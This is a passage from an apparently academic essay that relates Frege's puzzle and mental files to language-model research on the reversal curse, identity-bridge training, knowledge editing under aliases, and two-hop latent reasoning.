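| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The differences between the two methods on the last two datasets are hard to interpret because BERT and Gemma differ in size and design. The zeros are clearer, since they show that a model did not learn to produce the source when it was always visible and used to predict the other words. Coda-Forno and colleagues found the same for the target. When they never hid B during training, a masked-word model could not even complete "A >".

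On Simple Reversal, hiding the source made masked fine-tuning at least partly successful, but masked-word training succeeded reliably only when the researchers hid both the source and the target.

The successful models had learned more than an association between A and B. When Coda-Forno and colleagues prompted them with "B >", for which A is a wrong answer, the models never answered A. In the made-up language, for example, a model that had learned that femp are more dangerous than glon did not complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

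### Distances and difference vectors

To find out how the models stored the two directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activity at the blank in "A > ___" and in "B < ___". They took it from the part of each layer that many researchers believe works as a memory, and measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the two patterns. For both methods, the patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In masked-word training, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

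This is weaker evidence for separate storage than it may appear. The activity at "A > ___" has to lead to B, and the activity at "B < ___" has to lead to A, so we would expect the two patterns to differ, at least in the later layers, even if the model used a single record for both. As a baseline for masked-word training, Coda-Forno and colleagues measured the distance between the patterns for one fact with its answer hidden and with its answer shown. But the answer is the same word in both patterns, so the baseline doesn't account for the effect of different answers.

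Their second test looked for a regular link between the two directions. Let F₁ be the activity for a fact, R₁ the activity for its reverse and F₂ the activity for some other fact. The researchers computed

Δ_reverse = F₁ − R₁ and Δ_other = F₁ − F₂

for many facts and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. If every fact differed from its reverse by the same list of numbers, the probe would soon learn to recognise it. Guessing gives 50%. A probe that does no better has found no direction that distinguishes the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to another fact.

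After masked fine-tuning, the probe was at chance even when the other fact was unrelated, whereas after masked-word training it failed mainly when the other fact had the same source. The distances suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by source more strongly, but the probe results suggest that masked-word training does. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that models trained with either method store the two directions as separate entries.

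They acknowledge that a linear probe could miss a nonlinear link. It could also miss some linear ones. Suppose a model represents each fact by two numbers and reverses it by swapping them. Then (5, 2) becomes (2, 5), a difference of (3, −3), and (1, 4) becomes (4, 1), a difference of (−3, 3). The same rule reverses both facts, but the differences point in opposite directions. Over many facts, the differences could cancel out, and the probe would find nothing.

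### A model with linked directions

In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on the relationships in 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out who was whose father or mother, which the models could infer from facts about sons, daughters and spouses. All the models memorised the training facts. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, some also answered almost every question about the missing parents, while others still failed.

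Kim and colleagues then compared a model that had succeeded with one that had failed. They tested whether a single matrix M for each relation could pick out the right relative through the score

**s**ᵀM**o**,

where **s** and **o** are the model's representations of two people. In the successful model, this worked more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, where chance was one in three. A probe that looked for a constant difference between **s** and **o** was near or below chance. The failed model had no such structure. Because **s**ᵀM**o** equals **o**ᵀMᵀ**s**, one matrix can serve in both directions: the matrix for "husband", with its rows and columns swapped, works for "wife".

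They also edited single facts inside the models. The change carried over to the reversed fact in the successful model, as we would expect if the two directions depended on shared information, but not in the failed model. This is better evidence about storage than distances are, because it tests what the model uses. The task was made easier by relatives sharing a family name, which meant that the question contained most of the answer's name. But the result shows that a model can learn to reverse facts with the two directions linked, even if the models in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments did not.

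### What correct answers leave open

A model that answers in both directions could therefore have linked records, as Kim and colleagues' successful model seems to, or two separate records. It could also have a single one-way record and find the answer by searching. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models that reasoned before answering recovered some reversed facts about the invented celebrities, though they did better when the facts were in the prompt. All three models could get the same score.

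A model's success in both directions, or its failure in one, is not good evidence of whether it has one mode of presentation of Barrington or two.

A different behavioural test could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could first use masked training to teach a model that Ann's husband is Ben, so that it answers in both directions. They could then use next-token training to teach it that her husband is now Carl, always putting her name before his, and ask who Carl's wife is. The model should be able to name Ann if its records are linked, but if it has two separate entries, it would have no record leading from Carl to her.

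Even if the entries are separate, they give no special support to narrow content. Both record the same marriage between the same two people, and together they let the model answer the same questions as a single two-way entry would.

### Two entries about one person

Separate entries for a fact and its reverse don't imply separate representations of the people involved. Someone with an address book may write "teacher: Ben" on Ann's page and "pupil: Ann" on Ben's. The book then contains the fact twice, and its owner could cross out either entry and leave the other, but Ann still has only one page. A mental file can likewise hold many beliefs about one person. The simple memory grid described earlier also had only one list of numbers for each item, although it needed separate products for forward and backward recall.

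Coda-Forno and colleagues compared patterns for whole facts, so their results don't show which kind of model they had. A better test would use a further fact about the source. Suppose a model has learned that Ann lives in Hartford and can name her as Ben's pupil. If it can also answer where Ben's pupil lives, without first writing Ann's name, it has connected the Ann it reaches through Ben with the Ann in its stored fact about Hartford. If it can't, it is like the looped transformers that identified Bob but could not use what they had learned about him.

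## "Alice is Alice": training on trivial identities

Someone who can already use the name "Alice" learns nothing from the sentence "Alice is Alice", and this is half of Frege's puzzle. Yet adding similar sentences to a language model's training text can change which questions it answers correctly.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Xutao Ma and colleagues tried training on trivial identities as a remedy for the reversal curse. Their models learned facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and then had to name Bob's wife. They added an "identity bridge" to the training data, a set of sentences linking each person to himself or herself, such as "Alice is Alice". With these sentences, a one-layer transformer learned to answer all the reversed questions about ten couples, and a pretrained model with a billion weights answered roughly half the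 reversed questions about a hundred couples. Without them, the larger model scored close to zero.

### How identities can create a reverse link

A small table illustrates the argument about the one-layer transformer. Suppose the model learns about several couples, including Alice and Bob. Each column stands for a name in the question, and each row for a name in the answer.

| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
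|---|---|---|
| Answer is Alice | 0 | x |
| Answer is Bob | 1 | 0 |

Each entry measures how much the name in the question raises the right wife's score above other wives' scores, or the right husband's score above other husbands' scores. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires the entry that equals 1. The model can name Bob's wife only if x is above zero, but no training sentence requires that.

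Training still affects x. Even after the model has fitted its training sentences, the algorithm keeps adjusting the weights, and it tends towards weights that fit the sentences while being as small as possible overall. For this kind of transformer, as Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, proved, the measure of size that matters is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values describe how much the matrix stretches space along its main directions. If a matrix with two rows and two columns has singular values σ₁ and σ₂, then

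(σ₁ + σ₂)² = sum of the squared entries + 2 × |determinant|.

Written row by row, the matrix in the table is [[0, x], [1, 0]]. Its squared entries add up to 1 + x², and its determinant is −x. Its nuclear norm is therefore

√(1 + x² + 2|x|) = 1 + |x|,

which is smallest when x = 0. So the model learns nothing in the reverse direction.

Now add "Alice is Alice" and "Bob is Bob". These sentences require a 1 in each of the other two places, so the matrix becomes [[1, x], [1, 1]]. For x between 0 and 1, its nuclear norm is

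√(3 + x² + 2(1 − x)) = √(4 + (1 − x)²).

This falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then rises again. Training now favours a link from Bob to Alice, although no sentence has mentioned Bob's wife.

At x = 1 all four entries are the same, so the model can store them with a single hidden number for the couple. Either name activates this number, which raises the scores of both. The word "wife" or "husband" in the question then determines which of the two the model names.

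The table simplifies the published result. The full proof covers two or more couples and also accounts for how strongly each name favours wives or husbands as a group. In the full problem, x need not reach 1. Ma and colleagues prove that x is above zero and that the right wife outscores every other person, including Bob himself, provided the minimisation problem has only one solution.

### What the proof assumes

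In the proof, the embedding of "wife" is the negative of the embedding of "husband". When the model learns that "husband" should raise the scores of husbands and lower those of wives, "wife" automatically does the opposite. The model therefore starts with part of what it needs to infer one direction of a marriage from the other. Ma and colleagues defend this as an idealised version of what pretraining teaches, because earlier research found that relations between words often correspond to directions among their embeddings. They also give the relation in "Alice is Alice" an embedding of zero, and make the model attend equally to the name and the relation.

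The result also depends on the transformer in the proof having two separate weight matrices, which it multiplies together. A model that merges them into one can compute the same functions, but Huang and colleagues show that training then keeps the sum of the squared entries small instead of the nuclear norm. For the matrix with identities, that sum is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the identities would not strengthen the reverse link. An earlier analysis, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024), attributed the curse to asymmetric weights, but it used a merged matrix.

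Huang and colleagues confirmed the difference on a related task. Both versions of the transformer fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices could draw the conclusions the researchers had left out of it. So the effect of a trivial sentence can depend on a design detail that doesn't change what the model can express.

### The sentences that worked in a pretrained model

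For the larger experiment, Ma and colleagues randomly paired real first names and fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions and answers about the couples. They first tried the most literal version of the identity bridge, adding "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" to "The husband of Alice is Bob". The model never learned the reversed facts. About 60% of the time, it copied the name in the question and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

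The version that reached about 50% used different sentences:

- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"
- "The name of Bob is Bob"

"The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" presents Alice in two ways, by name and through her husband, so it is not a bare "a = a". Someone who had never heard of Alice would learn from it that she is married, but someone who already knew that her husband was Bob would learn nothing, since the wife of a woman's husband is the woman herself, at least where people have only one spouse.

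Taken literally, "The name of Bob is Bob" is about a word, so it isn't quite "a = a" either. What people call Bob is a matter of convention, as Frege noted about names in general. But anyone who can use the name competently already knows that Bob is called Bob. A reader who knows the forward fact learns nothing more from either sentence about who married whom.

A person could use these sentences to find Bob's wife by substitution. If the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and Alice's husband is Bob, then Bob's wife is Alice. Ma and colleagues explain the model's success differently. In training, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a property, since the name of each is Bob, and "Alice's husband" has a second property, having Alice as his wife. They propose that the model extends the second property to Bob because he has the first.

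A model can take that step without treating Alice's husband and Bob as the same man. Huang and colleagues found that pretrained models extend properties in this way even when the pattern is arbitrary. They invented people and paired the country each one lived in with a programming language. After seeing both facts about a few people, the models tended to predict the matching language for others when they had learned only the country. For one of the five models, Gemma-2-9B, the matching language had an average rank of 0.19 among all the candidates, where 0 would mean it always came first. A model that relies on such associations might also transfer facts from one man called Bob to another, so its correct answer about Alice's husband is weak evidence that it has coordinated two representations of him.

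The success was also sensitive to the length of the names and the strength of weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights. Accuracy approached 100% with one-token names, such as "34", but fell to 10% with three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that longer names make reversal harder. Mean accuracy was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

### "Bob is Bob" in two-step questions

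Ma and colleagues took the identity bridge from research on two-step questions, such as "Who is the wife of Alice's son?", where Alice's son is Bob and Bob's wife is Carol. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) point out in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that ordinary training on the two separate facts never requires the model to treat "Bob" the answer as equivalent to "Bob" the input.

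Lin, Chen and Xu tested whether a small model treated "Alice's son" as interchangeable with "Bob". They took the model's internal state after the equivalent of "Alice's son" and inserted it where the model would normally read "Bob" in a question about his wife. The model should have answered "Carol" if it treated the two as interchangeable, but it failed completely. They then added sentences to the training data that mapped each middle entity, such as Bob, to itself. With these identities, models of several designs could answer two-step questions without having seen any such questions in training. Accuracy was nearly perfect when each person had only one relation of the first kind, such as "son", and declined as the number of such relations rose to nine. Removing the identities for some of the entities reduced accuracy roughly in proportion.

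Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, found an even sharper contrast. A GPT-2 model scored 99.7% when trained with identities and 0% when trained without them. They comment that "Bob is Bob" is not trivial for such a model.

However, the test question contained only the first person and the second relation. In the family example, it would include "Alice" and "wife" but not "son". The model therefore succeeded by treating Alice's son's wife as Alice's own wife. Its internal states for people like Alice and Bob also had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 when it was trained with identities, compared with 0.02 without them. Alice and Bob are different people, so this is closer to confusing two things than to recognising a single thing.

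Lin, Chen and Xu found signs of the same shortcut in pretrained models. After fine-tuning on single facts, a model given a phrase like "the novel was born in the city of" favoured the birthplace of the novel's author, even though the phrase doesn't mention an author. But when they trained small models with strong weight decay, or started them with very small weights, the state after "Alice's son" moved towards the state for "Bob". "Alice's son" and "Bob" do refer to the same person, so this result is better evidence that trivial identities can help a model connect two representations of one person.

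Large models may not need training on sentences like "Alice is Alice". Lin, Chen and Xu suggest that pretraining already provides something like an identity bridge, because models learn to copy and restate text.

### Equations in an artificial language

A different kind of evidence comes from an artificial language of logic. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, used formulas that combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "(T and F)" and "(F or F)" are both false, so the training text could contain

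(T and F) = (F or F).

The training data never had T or F alone on either side of the equals sign, so no sentence directly stated a formula's truth value.

Wu and colleagues trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on hundreds of millions of these equations. They then froze it and trained a probe to decide whether two formulas had the same truth value, using only the model's internal activity for each. They tested the probe on new formulas, where guessing would score 50%. A probe on a model with random weights did no better than guessing, so the probe could not determine the truth values without a trained model.

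They repeated the experiment with different training sets. In some, every equation "a = b" came with its reverse, "b = a". In others, it came with the trivial equations "a = a" and "b = b".

| | Without "a = a" and "b = b" | With "a = a" and "b = b" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "b = a" | 50.5% | 92.7% |
| With "b = a" | 50.3% | 98.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the trivial equations. Reversed equations had no effect on their own, but adding them to the trivial ones raised accuracy by a further six points. Practice with each formula on both sides of the equals sign can't explain the trivial equations' effect, since the reversed equations provided that practice too.

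Wu and colleagues think the trivial equations help the model learn what "=" means. If the model saw only pairs of different formulas, the sign could stand for many relations, and sharing a truth value would be hard to pick out. Seeing exactly the same formula on both sides is a much simpler clue that "=" has something to do with sameness.

A probe can miss what a model has learned, so a score near 50% does not prove that the model learned nothing. Wu and colleagues also trained a masked-word model on the full set of equations. The same simple probe scored 50.1% on this model, but the model was right 95.4% of the time when evaluating formulas directly. The next-token model, also trained on the full set, scored 97.0% on that direct test. Without direct results for the other training sets, we can't tell whether the trivial equations gave the model new information about truth values or made that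 information easier for the probe to read.

Ordinary text is also very different from this training set. Wu and colleagues observe that a text that calls corgis the cutest dogs will not usually add that corgis are corgis. They leave open whether a small share of such identity statements would be enough.

### Cognitive value and training

None of these results makes "Alice is Alice" informative in Frege's sense. A sentence's cognitive value concerns what someone who understands it can learn from it. In terms of mental files, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative because it gives a hearer with two files on Venus a reason to connect them. Philosophers disagree about whether the two files then merge, as a lecture at the Collège de France argues, or remain separate but linked. On either view, "Hesperus is Hesperus" normally involves only one file, so the hearer has nothing to connect.

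Training on "The name of Alice is Alice" can change a model even though the sentence contains no new information about Alice, because the model may not yet predict its words. If the model gives the next token a probability of P, the penalty is −log P, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it. An untrained model may give "Alice" a probability of one in a thousand after "The name of Alice is". The penalty is then log 1,000, the same as for a surprising fact with that probability. As P approaches 1, the penalty and the adjustments shrink towards zero. Because the model uses the same weights for many sentences, learning to complete this one can also change its answer to a question about Bob's wife.

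People do something similar when they meet a new colleague called Siobhan and repeat "Siobhan, Siobhan" under their breath. They learn nothing more about her, but they may recall her name more easily the next day.

This difference is hard to describe in Claude Shannon's information theory, in which applying a fixed rule to data cannot add information. A simple program could produce "Alice is Alice" and "Bob is Bob" from a list of names, so these sentences should add nothing to a training set that already has the names. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that measures like Shannon's assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose measuring the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, and show that computation can increase it. Their examples do not include trivial identities, but their distinction between limited and unlimited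 observers fits the experiments here.

Finzi and colleagues also note that the order in which two pieces of data arrive doesn't change their total information for an unlimited observer. The order can make a large difference for a model. Xu and colleagues taught models that a chair and a sofa are both used for resting and that a sofa is furniture, then tested whether they would classify a chair as furniture. One model with 8 billion weights answered 75% of such questions correctly when it learned the classification last, but only 34% when it learned the shared use last. A person who remembers all three facts can draw the conclusion whichever one they learned last.

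A defender of narrow content could again appeal to conceptual role, since training on trivial identities affects which conclusions the model reaches about Bob. But changing the weight decay has a similar effect, even with the same training sentences. The defender could accept that weight decay helped determine the content, just as a person's brain chemistry may affect which concepts they acquire. A simpler explanation is that weight decay affected how well the model could use the same facts about Alice and Bob.

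These results also complicate the fourth check for a Frege case, which is whether learning an identity closes the gap between two names. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" and it begins to apply what it knew about Twain to Clemens. It may have learned that they are one man, or the extra training may have helped by reorganising its weights. To find out, the researchers could fine-tune a second copy on "Mark Twain is Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens is Samuel Clemens". If that copy improved just as much, its improvement could not come from learning that Twain was Clemens.

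## Facts learned under one name and asked under another

Fred learned that Twain was vain and didn't apply this to Clemens. Researchers can put a language model in a similar position by changing a fact under one name and asking about it under another. Knowledge editing methods change single facts in a trained model without retraining all of it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested how far such changes spread. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. If the edit worked, the model should also name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, another name for Prince.

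Cohen and colleagues took their aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tried three editing methods on models with up to 20 billion weights. Accuracy under aliases was at least 86.8% for every combination of model, method and type of fact.

But the test is easier than Fred's situation. Cohen and colleagues kept only the questions a model had answered correctly before the edit, which tends to remove aliases the model had never connected with the person. An alias can also contain the edited name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", whereas "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" have no word in common.

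The edits mostly failed when the question described the person through another fact, such as "the founder of Paisley Park Records" for Prince. Edited versions of GPT-2 gave the new answer to these questions only 13.6%, 37.7% or 39.1% of the time, depending on the editing method.

The way one of these methods, ROME, works suggests why. It adds a grid of numbers, computed partly from the model's activity at the name "Prince", to a layer's weights. As in Wang and Sun's account of entanglement, the change then affects another expression in proportion to a dot product, which roughly measures how much that expression's activity overlaps with the activity at "Prince".

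Suppose the dot product is 1 for "Prince", 0.9 for "Prince Roger Nelson" and 0.1 for "the founder of Paisley Park Records". The alias then receives nine-tenths of the change and the description a tenth. In general, the more similarly the model already represents two names, the more an edit made under one affects the other. The high scores for aliases therefore suggest that a person's names often produce similar activity by the time they reach the edited layers. A description requires an extra step, because the model must first work out who founded the record label.

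Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found the same weakness in a newer editing method, AlphaEdit. When a question described the subject of the edited fact without naming it, the edited models answered correctly 2% to 12% of the time.

Models do much better when the new fact is in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues began questions to GPT-3 with a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". GPT-3 then answered every alias question correctly, and between 66% and 91% of the questions that used a description. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the same technique scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME across all the tests.

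Researchers rarely test aliases. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares its benchmark with ten earlier ones, of which only one, by Cohen and colleagues, covers aliases of the person or thing that the edited fact is about. *UniEdit* adds aliases of the answer and questions that combine an alias with several steps of reasoning. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses the questions about Prince and the founder of his record label.

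### Aliases in ordinary questions

Even models that nobody has edited can get a fact right under one name and wrong under another. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models on the same facts while changing only the name of the thing in question, using Wikipedia page titles and the other names that redirect to those pages. Every class of model, including strong commercial ones, was sometimes inconsistent. Alternative names and abbreviations caused the most inconsistency. For example, models that could answer about *The New York Times* often failed when the question said "NYT".

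Sometimes a model failed under the official title but succeeded under the alternative name. The training text may explain this. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that what a model learns about people depends partly on how the text mentions them, for example as "Donald Trump", "the 47th president" or "he". If most sentences stating a fact use one name, the model is trained more on retrieving the fact from that name.

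These failures pass the first two checks for a Frege case, since the names share a referent and the model has the fact under one of them. The fourth check is harder to apply because the questions don't test whether the model has learned that the two names corefer. A large commercial model has surely learned what "NYT" stands for, so its failure looks like a recall failure. With an obscure pen name, the model might be as ignorant as Fred. Researchers could find out by also asking each model who or what the alias stands for.

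### The chatbot made by Latent AI

Invented facts let experimenters control what a model has learned. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. Other training documents stated that a company called Latent AI had released Pangolin, but never mentioned German. The researchers then asked the models to answer an ordinary English question as Latent's AI assistant would.

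They illustrate what they are looking for with a Frege case. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Likewise, the model has information about Pangolin but will use it only if it connects Pangolin with the assistant it is supposed to imitate.

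The models rarely made the connection. The best, a Llama model with 13 billion weights, behaved correctly 9% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained GPT-3. But the models also did poorly when the prompt named the chatbot they were to imitate. With one wording of the prompt, the same Llama model scored about 23% on named chatbots, mostly by imitating one that always repeats the same sentence. GPT-3 scored at most 6% on named chatbots when the training documents repeated each description in a single wording. With 300 paraphrases of each description it scored 17%, and adding examples of other chatbots' responses raised this further.

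Most of the difficulty was therefore in acting on a description at all. Even the smallest models could learn to answer questions about what a chatbot did. The exact wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. With one wording, the largest GPT-3 model never answered in German, even when the prompt named Pangolin. With another, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time when the prompt mentioned only Pangolin's maker. The second result shows that a model can combine the two documents. The low scores are still poor evidence of two modes of presentation, because the models often couldn't use the fact under either one.

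### Russ's spouse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested models on facts instead of behaviour. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about invented people. From one pair of documents, the model learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the model where Russ's spouse was born. "Hay" and "Russ's spouse" refer to the same person, and the fact about the marriage gave the model the identity it needed to answer.

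There were 693 such sets of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. Balesni and colleagues tested the models on the other 243. They trained the models on 30 wordings of each question and chose names that were single tokens for Llama 3, which rules out the difficulty with longer names that Wang and Sun found.

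The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. When they could write out their reasoning, they usually answered the two-step questions too, with sentences such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect didn't show even partial success, since on average they gave the right city no higher a probability than a city picked at random from the other answers.

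One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. A model that answers silently must identify Hay before it reaches the layers that store her birthplace. If training put each fact in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, but the models still failed. In another experiment, they rewarded a middle layer for producing the spouse's name, which the models learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

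The models did answer some questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document, and also when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. The shared document may have helped because, if "Showing" comes after "Russ" in the same text, training can link Russ directly to Showing without the model having to connect Russ's spouse with Hay. Success with the prompt is more relevant to the third check, because it shows that a model can sometimes take the step silently when both facts are in the prompt. But *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting premises.

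A model can also combine separately learned facts silently if it learned one of them in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues taught a model that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked for facts about her favourite language that the model had learned in pretraining, such as its creator, Martin Odersky. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model named Nadia's favourites more than 99% of the time. It correctly answered about 65% of questions that named the real thing, such as Scala, and about 20% of the two-step questions, which referred to it only as Nadia's favourite. So the design of these models does not rule out silent combination.

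Balesni and colleagues suspect that a representation of Hay that works for producing her name may not work for looking up facts about her, which is close to Wang and Sun's conjecture. Balesni's group does not explain why one pretrained fact should make such a difference.

### When a description converges on a name

If "Russ's spouse" and "Hay" produced the same pattern of activity in the middle layers, the model could use everything it had learned about Hay to answer questions about Russ's spouse. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) tests for such convergence by treating each mention of a person or thing as a point in the model's space of activity and measuring whether mentions of one entity form a compact cluster away from mentions of others. Its results suggest that training on text alone gives models some of this structure. As with probes, though, a cluster doesn't show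 that the model uses the similarity when it answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier evidence that a model can identify the entity in the middle of a two-step question but not use it in the higher layers.

Shi tested directly whether models can use a new fact. Shi changed facts about people, such as someone's country of citizenship, and then asked the models who was head of state of that person's country. After fine-tuning, the models stated the new fact 97–100% of the time. The table gives their accuracy on 213 questions that required a further inference from it.

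| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before any change | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning with practice at reasoning | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Shi's method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

Suppose a model has learned that a woman's citizenship has changed from French to Japanese. When asked for her country, it outputs "Japan", but when asked for her country's head of state, it may name the president of France. To find out why, Shi compared the model's activity at the end of "the country she is a citizen of" with its activity when processing the name of each country. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the activity for the description was closer to that for the new country than the old one in 23% of questions before ordinary fine-tuning and only 38% after. The training had changed the model's answer about her country but had little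 effect on the representation used to find the head of state.

Shi's method adds a penalty that pulls the two together:

L = ‖**h**(description) − **h**(name)‖² / ‖**h**(name)‖².

Here **h**(description) is the activity at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and **h**(name) is the original model's activity at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The penalty is zero when the two match. A second penalty keeps the activity for descriptions of other people's countries from changing. Adding practice questions to fine-tuning, as another method does, had much less effect, as the table shows.

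It helped to pull the description towards the richer representation that the model builds after reading "Japan". Accuracy was only 22–27% when Shi instead pulled it towards the vector that makes the model output "Japan", or towards the embedding that the model starts from when it reads "Japan".

Swapping activity between texts gave causal evidence. When Shi replaced the activity at the description with activity from reading the new country's name, accuracy in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Using activity for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. In models trained with the new penalty, restoring the activity for the old country reduced accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%.

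This is the best evidence in these studies that coreferring expressions can have separate representations in a model and that bringing them together lets the model combine facts. The separation occurs with real facts as well as invented ones. With their original knowledge, the models answered only about half of the two-step questions. When Qwen2.5 already had both facts, retraining it on the first with Shi's method raised accuracy on a set of such questions from 75% to 89%, although this gave the model no new information. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%.

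A person can behave rather like the model that says "Japan" and then names the president of France. Someone who knows that her brother has moved may still drive to his old house. She does this out of habit, not because she has two modes of presentation of his home. Shi's edited models are more like her than like Fred in one respect, because their original knowledge competes with the new fact. Balesni and colleagues' models still failed, although they had learned no earlier spouse for Russ that could compete with the new one.

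Shi also tried the method on Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things. It raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing. So the method also helps when there is no earlier fact to overcome.

### City 50337

Models can also connect two names when nobody states that they corefer. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". One training example gives the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as 11,800 kilometres, but none identifies City 50337 as Paris.

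The distances make it possible to work this out. A distance from Santiago puts the city on a circle around Santiago, and a distance from Sydney gives a second circle that crosses the first at no more than two points. A third distance is usually enough to tell which point is right. The experimenters made the task harder by adding random errors of up to 200 kilometres and by leaving out cities within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one. Each of the five hidden cities appeared in about 5,000 examples.

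When asked which city had a given code, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. A model that had learned which five cities were involved, but not which code belonged to which, would average at most 20%. The models also used information about the cities from before fine-tuning. In a multiple-choice question about a common food in City 50337, with four other options from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right answer a 57% probability. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on these tests.

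The models had some hints. Every prompt explained that a company had given codes to cities around the world, and that the assistant had access to the cities' real names. The models were therefore told that each code stood for a real city, but not which one. The researchers also chose five famous cities to hide because, in their experience, models mistook Ankara for Istanbul when Ankara was the hidden city, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities.

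Mistaking Ankara for Istanbul is the opposite of a Frege case, since the model treats two things as one. The mistake also suggests that the model reaches its answer by something more like recognition than calculation. Someone may similarly mistake a tall man with a familiar beard for a film star, because film stars are the tall bearded men she has seen most often.

In this experiment, GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline on the questions about cities when its prompt contained up to 200 of the training examples and it could not write out its reasoning. The model seems to have connected "City 50337" with Paris gradually during training, not when it processed the question. The third check assumes that a model makes connections most easily within a prompt, which holds for two short sentences about Russ and Hay but not for hundreds of noisy distances.

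GPT-3.5 learned that City 50337 was Paris from distances alone, but GPT-4o could not use the plain statement that Russ is married to Hay. Shi's findings suggest an explanation. In the training on distances, "City 50337" was usually in the question, and the model had to treat it as a place to predict the answer. This would have pushed the code towards a representation that later layers could use like "Paris". In the training on marriages, the model had to output "Hay" after reading about Russ. It could do this without representing "Russ's spouse" as anything like "Hay" when it read the phrase. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by measuring whether the activity at "City 50337" moves towards the activity at "Paris" during training.

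### Whether more time helps

Fred could think about his neighbour for a week and still not write the letter, because he has no information that would let him work out that Clemens is Twain. Balesni and colleagues' models needed to write only a few words to make such a connection. Once a model has written "Hay", it reads the name as part of its own text and can retrieve where she was born. Writing the name does for the model roughly what learning the identity does for Fred, except that the model gets the identity from its own weights.

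The model had learned who Russ's spouse was and could state it, so by the fourth check its silent failures are not cases of ignorance. Even after learning the identity, it answered correctly only when the identity was brought into the text. The woman who can't immediately say which friend was born on 3 March is in a similar position, since she can answer if she has time to go through what she remembers.

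Someone could object that this gives the model too much help. People can often answer a question such as "Where was your boss's wife born?" without saying a name aloud, and some uses of a model involve only one pass through the layers, with no intermediate text. If we take the thinker to be the model during one such pass, it does have two representations of Hay that it fails to connect, though the longer process, which includes what the model writes and reads back, can usually connect them.

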